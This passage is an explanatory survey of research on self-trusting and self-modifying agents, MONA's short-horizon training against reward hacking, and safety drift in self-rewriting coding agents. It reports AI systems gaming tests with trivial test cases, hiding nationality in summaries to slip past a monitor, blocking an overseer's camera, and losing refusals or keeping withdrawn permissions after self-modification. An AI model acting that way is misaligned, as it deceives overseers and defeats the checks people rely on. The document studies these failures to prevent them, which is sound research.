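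Wyeth and Hutter call their self-predicting version of AIXI joint AIXI. It has difficulty in the world where observations repeat its actions because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they can't include the agent itself. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling would also work in environments with randomness.

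They prefer a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, whose hypotheses do include agents like itself. But this version has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how such a model would treat an agent that repeatedly improves itself. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an embedded agent can safely change its own goals or way of deciding.

### Trusting a later self that reasons better

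Self-AIXI's guarantee holds only if its policy class contains a policy that matches its later behaviour action by action. A limited agent can't have such a policy for a later self that reasons better than it does. If it could work out each of that self's choices, it could already choose just as well. It may still be able to predict the outcome, as a club player can expect a grandmaster to win without foreseeing the moves.

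*Embedded Agency* calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent should be able to rely on its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without knowing exactly what that self will do. Standard Bayesian decision theory is little help because it assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would gain nothing from thinking longer, so its later self could not reason better from the same evidence.

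Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff developed a formal approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it would approve a successor built on the same principles, which would approve another, like identical tiles spreading across a floor. In a simple version, an agent that acts only after proving an action safe considers a successor that follows the same rule but can search longer for proofs. The agent can't predict the successor's actions, but it knows the successor will have proved each one safe. An external review in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* gives a practical example of the same problem, software installing a new version of itself.

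To approve the successor, the agent must be able to infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof that it is safe. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this inference. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by this theorem, a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. If a system could prove this for every statement, including 0 = 1, it could therefore prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

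The agent can still check each of the successor's proofs, but then the successor can't act alone. It can also approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. An agent that started ten levels up in a hierarchy of such systems could approve a chain of ten successors, each logically weaker than the last, but the tenth couldn't approve any. Adding axioms doesn't help, because, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, no consistent extension of a system can prove, for every statement, that the statement holds if the extended system proves it.

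An agent could also trust its successors without a proof that they are trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* warns that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, and will put off tasks forever because they can do them later. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. It leaves the button to its successor, confident that the successor will make sure someone presses it. The successor reasons the same way, as does every later one, so nobody ever presses the button. Lattimore and Hutter's waiting agent postpones because its window keeps moving, but these agents can postpone even if they consider the whole future.

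Progress on the problem has been limited. The results that *Embedded Agency* surveys apply only to restricted kinds of agents, such as satisficers, which look for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most formal models of agents rely, become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning. It offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

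*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests replacing proofs with heuristic estimates, which an agent revises as it meets new arguments. An estimator that trusted itself would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule out this kind of self-trust, but studying it properly would require a much clearer idea of how such an estimator could work.

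## MONA: short horizons used to remove the motive for tampering

An agent that doesn't care what reward its later self will get has no need to predict or trust that self. In many of the earlier cases, this short-sightedness made an agent harm itself. But it can also stop an agent from tampering with the measurements that people use to judge or train it, because tampering usually sets the agent back at first and benefits it later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

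MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in ways its designers wouldn't want. Developers usually change the reward after they notice a hack, but this fails if they can't tell that anything is wrong. They are most likely to miss a hack that takes several steps, each of which looks innocent.

### An overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early action that raises later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA maximises only

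immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. This is the standard score of a one-step plan, with the overseer's judgement as the tail estimate. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or another language model, but must not base the approval on the action's actual outcome. In practice, the trainers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, so a reward at the second step never affects what the agent learns about the first.

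MONA shortens the horizon used in training, but the agent may still plan ahead, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. However, training reinforces a far-sighted step only if the step brings immediate reward or the overseer approves of it.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its training objective through that thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the approval. It therefore gains nothing by arranging its later rewards, but it can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

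### Three environments

The main experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards for both, so only the horizon differs.

| | Test-driven development | Loan applications | Camera Dropbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Table of values or small neural network |
| Steps per episode | 2 | 2 | Up to 50 |
| How the hack starts | Writing trivial tests | Hiding nationality in a summary | Blocking a camera |
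| What it gains later | Full marks for bad code | More rewarded decisions | Reward for a second box |

In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. An automated judge rewards tests that are valid and correct, without checking how much of the problem they cover. The model also earns a reward for each test its program passes, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

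After about 500 training steps, the full-horizon agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, its only test was a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

The judge gives ten copies of a correct test the same marks as ten varied ones, so MONA removes the agent's motive to write bad tests but doesn't give it a motive to write good ones. Like the ignorant chess agent, it was roughly indifferent between repeated and varied tests, and it probably wrote varied ones because the language model already happened to favor them.

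In the loan task, the rewarded decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The designers want the agent to ignore nationality, but an applicant's cash flow gives the rewarded answer only 70 percent of the time. The agent first summarises the application and then decides from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality in the summary. A decision earns 1 if it matches the rewarded answer and −1 if it doesn't, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

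The MONA agent averaged roughly that. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor, but its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants and to use that tone when deciding. It developed this hidden code even in a run that mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, so the monitor wasn't the cause. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

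In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. But the agent can hack this setup by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the neural-network agent hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the rates were 0 and 99.9 percent.

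MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that started out hacking every time, and this took about as long as training a new agent from scratch. So the method can work even after an agent has discovered the hack. The team also built an auction environment in which two agents could collude, but ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion there, so it couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

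### What the short horizon costs

On the loan task, an agent trained with MONA misses out on reward that the designers didn't want it to earn. Such an agent would also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and correct.

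A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the value of each resulting situation under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action instead of copying the expert's. If the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy.

Heath tested MONA with less reliable approval. The overseer was a pair of simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack, so this is weak evidence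 that learned approval is safe. There seem to be few other follow-ups, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the methods for addressing deception in AI agents.

### Lengthening the horizon

A designer can choose a horizon between MONA's single step and the whole episode by adding up the rewards of the next M steps and using approval for the rest. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps and found that hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking began only at longer horizons.

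With a noisy overseer, the agent needed a horizon longer than one step to do well, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the agent is six steps from pushing in a box, and the overseer's approval is the value of finishing the task as intended. A step closer leaves five steps and is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while a step away leaves seven and is worth 0.93. Random errors in the approval can easily be larger than this difference of 0.02. A longer horizon helps because it includes the reward of 1 for the box. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to hack.

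A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes has to guess conservatively. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the reward. In a three-step example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also complete the first half of a long hack by accident, because that half earns a high reward by itself. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that they never occur.

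### Tampering with the judge and damaging oneself

In all three environments, the agent corrupts the process that evaluates it. Whether it also corrupts itself depends on its goal. When the agent writes trivial tests, bad programs get high marks, and training on those marks makes it a worse programmer. This is self-corrupting if its goal is to write good programs, but not if its goal is high marks, because the marks go up. Blocking the camera doesn't change the agent within the episode.

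As in the reversed version of the 20-step example, tampering costs something first and pays later, so a short horizon undervalues it. The designers want this error, just as they may want an agent to ignore interruptions. Whisky has the opposite timing, with the gain first and the loss later. A one-step agent counts the 5 points itself and depends on the overseer for everything else. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this, but the corridor figures show what the overseer would have to know:

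| The overseer's forecast | Drinking | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Drinks |
| Someone who never slips will walk the rest of the way | 50.2 | 45.2 | Drinks |
| The agent will walk as it really does after each choice | 28.9 | 44.1 | Abstains |

Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of constructing approval by how safe they are. In one of the safest, the overseers predict how they would complete the task themselves and approve of whatever would help them. This protects well against tampering, because a first step they couldn't understand wouldn't help them. But overseers who imagine walking to the gold themselves have no reason to object to the agent's drinking, as in the second row. In the next method on the list, the overseers judge how useful the action is if the agent continues, which can give the result in the third row if they know what whisky does to the agent.

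The overseer can't simply watch what an action leads to and base its approval on that. In one experiment on the loan task, the approval for each summary came from having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The trained agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone made the frozen model decide by nationality. The agent had no incentive to influence its own later choices, but it could still influence the frozen model's. If the overseer instead watches the agent's whole episode and passes back the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

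This makes actions that damage the agent hard to judge, because the most direct evidence of the damage comes afterwards. In the discussion of a blog post on the method, a team member recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action when an agent operates a computer. In the whisky example, the overseer would then see that the agent had drunk the whisky, but not how it walked afterwards.

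Some people avoid heroin because they foresee that it would change what they want. MONA gives an agent no reason to develop this foresight about itself, so the overseer has to foresee how the agent's actions would change its preferences.

### Changes that take only one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, which the short horizon didn't do. Designers can choose smaller steps to limit the harm one step can do and make each step easier to judge. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

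Self-modification may take only one step. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent installs a new policy with a single action. The *MONA* blog post, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, describes an agent that reasons about its own construction and takes one action to commit its future selves to its goals. Training wouldn't reward the agent for doing this, but might favour, for other reasons, the kind of agent that does it. A commenter compared the successive steps of a MONA agent to generations that each pursue their own interests and may try to constrain the next. The team replied that a good overseer should prevent most such conflict, though a bad enough one might not.

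### An outer loop can restore the incentive

Even a learner with no lookahead can end up acting for the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can influence the data they receive later. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

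They test for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. A learner with γ = 0 passes the test if it still defects, because it is supposed to ignore the next reward.

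A simple learner with γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ = 0, but in large populations with frequent replacement, they often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were earning more when population-based training compared them, so it copied them.

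A longer time scale explains only part of this. When a different outer loop maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, whereas population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

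The same correlation can distort Q-learning's value estimates when γ = 0 and there is no outer loop. If each action were equally likely to follow either previous action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But if the agent always repeated its last action, defecting would average −0.5 and cooperating 0. When the researchers chose the agent's first state and gave it one artificial memory of defecting after defecting, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without this start, it always learned to defect.

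Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mostly restored defection, but the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

Short horizons didn't help in a simulation of news recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence readers, so it shows only that an outer loop such as population-based training can increase that influence.

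Developers often train several versions of a system and keep the best. If they kept the MONA-trained agents with the highest total reward over whole episodes, they could favour the multi-step hacks that MONA was meant to discourage. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested this.

### What makes an agent myopic

In the unit test, a myopic agent is one that cares only about the current reward. By Lattimore and Hutter's criterion, such an agent is time-inconsistent, like any planner with a sliding window. MONA depends on this disagreement between the agent's selves at different times. If they cooperated, as the learners did under population-based training, the agent would behave as though it had a long horizon.

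Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) argues that learning tends to produce myopic agents by default. Suppose a network that answers a series of questions could give a slightly worse answer now to make a later question much easier. The later success strengthens whatever parts of the network answer the easy question, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. The part that worsened the earlier answer takes the full penalty for it but gets only a share of the later reinforcement, so training tends to weaken that part.

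Krueger and colleagues' experiments fit this argument. When context swapping gives the benefit of cooperation to a different learner, cooperation mostly disappears. Without swapping, the learner that made the sacrifice also gets the benefit, so the outer loop can select for cooperation. Demski's argument therefore seems to depend on how training assigns credit, and Demski didn't claim that every learning process produces short-sighted agents.

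Demski also used "directionality" for a predictor's tendency to change its beliefs to fit the world rather than change the world to fit its beliefs. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a short horizon doesn't ensure this. Training a network to reduce its errors could produce one whose goal is to lower the error value stored in the computer's memory. It would answer well until it could write an answer that exploited a software flaw to overwrite that value. This takes only one answer, so the network could be perfectly myopic and still tamper. Another commenter thought training would favour simpler goals that don't require a detailed model of the computer. Wei Dai replied that with diverse enough data and enough training, the simpler goals would eventually score worse. Demski agreed that myopia and directionality are different.

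Because the network's goal concerns a state of the world, the network has reasons to acquire resources and influence even if it is judged on one step. A stricter kind of myopia would have the agent value only its output and disregard what the output causes. Such a goal is hard to define, because any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. The definition has to exclude scores of this kind.

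An approval signal partly fits this description because it depends on how an action looks, not on what it leads to. But the overseer is part of the world, so an agent that wants approval could try to deceive or manipulate them. The approval also rewards actions for seeming useful in the long run. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training for long-term goals makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA's far-sighted approval could have this effect.

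A commenter on Demski's essay described how a goal could also change after training. A system starts with the goal of giving accurate answers. As it learns about itself, it finds that accurate answers always coincide with certain values in its memory, and its goal gradually shifts to those values. The system never acts to change its goal, so shortening its horizon wouldn't prevent the change.

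## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: judging a change by its immediate score

Most of the agents discussed so far changed themselves rarely or by accident, but there are some coding agents whose main task is to change themselves. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that holds its prompts, tools and working procedure. The scaffold is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it.

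Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* shows that the Gödel machine's proven rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. In practice, nobody can prove that a new tool or prompt will help a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test.

### Propose, test and keep

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, followed by 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising versions attempt 200. Every version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores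 below its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs in Python projects, while the original solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes such as a more precise editing tool and making several attempts at each task.

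The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected the first of these and ended the line there. The archive also limits the harm from a bad change. A version that damages itself wastes some computing time, but its parent is still available, whereas a drunk agent in the whisky world has no sober copy to return to.

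DGM's main assumption about later generations is that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume this because editing a scaffold is a programming task. In effect, each generation's score serves as the tail estimate for all the generations after it.

### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper first released in October 2025, tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants do. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, and define the agent's clade-metaproductivity as

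CMP(a) = E[the highest utility of any agent in a's clade when the search ends]

Utility here is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates CMP by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near this estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has few test results, so little-tested agents can still be chosen. HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a weak one early.

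Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran HGM, DGM and an earlier system called SICA, which always modifies the best-scoring version so far. They measured the correlation between each system's estimate and the best score among an agent's descendants, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The weighted correlations give more influence to estimates based on more tests.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
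|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled over the clade (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

For a fair comparison, HGM's estimate excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. The estimate still had an advantage because it used results from other descendants, which don't exist when an agent first decides whether to accept a change. Each system's figures also come from its own search, so the rows describe different sets of agents.

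The pooled estimate replaces an assumption about later selves with a record of what they did. Similarly, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky when its value estimates included several real steps. The pooled estimate also avoids part of the problem of trusting a more capable successor, since an agent can count the tasks its descendants solve even if it can't predict their solutions.

A system with exact CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Only the final agent's utility can count, every rewrite must use the same amount of resources, and tests must be repeatable and not affect later tests. A deployed agent does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

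### A family tree with the wrong favourite

In this invented example, an original agent solves 27 of 60 tasks and produces two children. Child A makes several attempts at every task, which raises its score but leaves its code hard to edit. Child B has a new editing tool that it doesn't yet use well. Each child then produces two of its own.

| | Own score | Its children's scores | Pooled score | Best descendant |
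|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 and 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (42%) | 40% |
| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 33 and 39 of 60 | 96 of 180 (53%) | 65% |

A scores higher on a one-generation test, and a rule that kept only improvements would discard B. The agents' own scores overstate the value of A's change and understate the value of B's.

Before A and B have children, their pooled scores are the same as their own scores, so HGM is also more likely to pick A. But its random draws would rank B higher about one time in eight, and almost every time once both have children. DGM can also pick B, and once B has successful children, DGM can build on them directly. The greater risk for DGM is that it spends too many rounds on A first.

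Pooling still covers only the generations that exist so far. If B's children had scored 24 and its grandchildren 39, a comparison made when only the children had been scored would still have favoured A.

### How much the pooled estimate helped

Each system had a budget of 800 task attempts. HGM and DGM used it up as follows:

| | SWE-bench score (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
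|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The experiments for all three systems cost about $5,000. HGM solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than DGM did, so the saving in computing time is the clearer result. Part of that saving comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel, which is unrelated to how HGM evaluates a version.

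In a larger run with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, HGM raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The improved agent also solved 40.1 percent of new tasks, compared with 34.8 percent for its ancestor, so it hadn't merely adapted to the benchmark.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's pooled estimate but gives the agent more evidence when it edits itself, such as another family's attempt at the same task. The agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent while its language model stayed the same.

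A newer comparison, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the method of selection may matter less than the original results implied. The team, which includes several of HGM's developers, started from an agent that solved 60 percent of 60 harder tasks. HGM raised this to 88.3 percent and DGM to 86.7, a difference of one task. The team's own system, ELITE, reached 85.6 percent without using any task scores while it evolved. It writes several modifications of the same parent, reads the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new program runs properly, but performance collapsed when the team removed the checks on the separate modifications.

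### What a coding score leaves out

All these scores measure how many programming tasks an agent can solve, not whether it refuses to write malware, keeps private data private or asks before deleting files. A rewrite could improve an agent's programming while weakening any of these dispositions, and both its own score and its descendants' scores would rise. Including scores from more generations wouldn't reveal the damage, because every generation takes the same kind of test.

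Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. They ran DGM in isolated environments with time limits, monitored its changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour. DGM also couldn't edit the code that chose parents and maintained the archive.

Other researchers have measured dispositions directly in self-evolving agents, which update themselves from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, concentrated on memory and tested seven language models before and after they had stored experience from harmless tasks. Some of the results were:

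| What changed | Language model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow for coding | Qwen2.5-72B | Refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory of web tasks | GPT-4o | Carried out harmful web requests | 37% | 50% |
| Memory of web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Carried out harmful web requests | 17% | 23% |
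| Memory of household tasks | GPT-4o | Carried out harmful household requests | 21.2% | 29.0% |

The first two rows come from Shao and colleagues, and the others come from Zhao and colleagues. If an agent's goals before the change included refusing harmful requests, these changes were self-corrupting.

The workflow in the second row, which looked harmless, generated three answers to each request and chose the best. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. The memories in the other rows recorded how to complete tasks, which made the agent more likely to act even when it should have refused.

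Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts could explain the change. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful web requests originally, 51 percent with memories gathered during use, and 38 percent when extra instructions of the same length replaced those memories. The content of the memories therefore seems to be the cause. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

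Shao and colleagues found a similar effect when they updated models' weights by training on self-generated data. Safety fell in every model they tested, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents drifted towards unaligned behaviour as they learned from interaction, and that current reinforcement learning methods gave limited protection.

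### Would an immediate test have caught it?

A safety test right after the change would have caught the losses in the table, since the researchers found them with ordinary before-and-after tests. Zhao and colleagues tested every 20 steps in their continuous experiments and found an early rise in harmful behaviour that never reversed and that a coding test would have missed.

Some changes take longer to show their effects. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The agent would have passed any safety test given before that refund.

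A flaw in a tool an agent writes may appear only when the agent reuses it. An agent might write a tool in one task that unpacks harmless archives correctly, then use it in a second task on a malicious archive that overwrites files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight language models, agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5 percent of cases on average. Without a comparison to agents that couldn't store tools, this figure doesn't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from reuse.

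*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison. Its agents, built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, worked as personal assistants on ordinary tasks and could edit their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and gave new tasks to each agent and to a copy that had never changed itself. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, which was convenient for the first task but unsafe for later ones.

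The researchers selected 720 tests that the unchanged copies passed, and the changed agents behaved unsafely in 316 of them. Across every version of the tests they tried, with 3,435 attempts each, changed agents failed 32 percent of the time and unchanged ones 24 percent. Even this difference may be too large, because the researchers revised the tests to find cases where only the changed agent failed. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own.

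### When a passing test goes out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that an immediate test can miss a dangerous change, in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly rewrite permission-checking programs to use fewer resources, and accepted only versions that passed the full set of safety tests.

One rewrite saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. This was safe under the original rules. After four generations, the researchers added a rule that let someone else withdraw a permission without changing the token. The rewritten program then kept acting on withdrawn permissions.

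Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 became unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All the original programs, kept as controls, also remained correct. The rewrites had therefore removed a protection that the original tests couldn't show to be necessary. In planning terms, each test covered only the current rules, not what might happen after they changed.

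New tests revealed the failures immediately, but that didn't always stop the unsafe programs from running. In 48 further histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used DGM's own functions to maintain an archive and choose parents. When the system went on ranking programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe one in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct one. When it retested the stored programs, it chose a correct one in all 48 histories, though three of those choices still failed on new combinations of events.

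Retesting only the programs that would serve as parents didn't help, because the unsafe program stayed in use. The system had to retest the program it was about to run. It also needed a rule for when every candidate failed. Keeping the current program left the system unsafe each time, while returning to the original restored safety. With full testing from the start, self-improvement still cut running costs by more than 43 percent, not counting the cost of the tests.

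### Predicting drift before accepting a change

Before accepting a change, none of the agents in these experiments predicted how it would affect their later dispositions. Researchers measured the drift afterwards, usually with tests the agents hadn't used to choose their changes. HGM's estimate is also retrospective, and concerns only coding skill. ELITE examines a change before adopting it, but checks whether pieces of code work together, not whether the new agent will still refuse harmful requests.

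Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for weaknesses before an agent stores it and again before each reuse, but they haven't tested this. They tested a simpler precaution, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning during later tasks. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It was least effective when the agent had changed its tools, catching about 55 percent of harmful outputs, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code is dangerous.

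*SAHOO* (2026) proposes checking for drift in every cycle of self-improvement, so that small deviations don't build up. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), developers' current safety frameworks instead time new assessments around model training, so nobody examines a scaffold that an agent rewrites in between.
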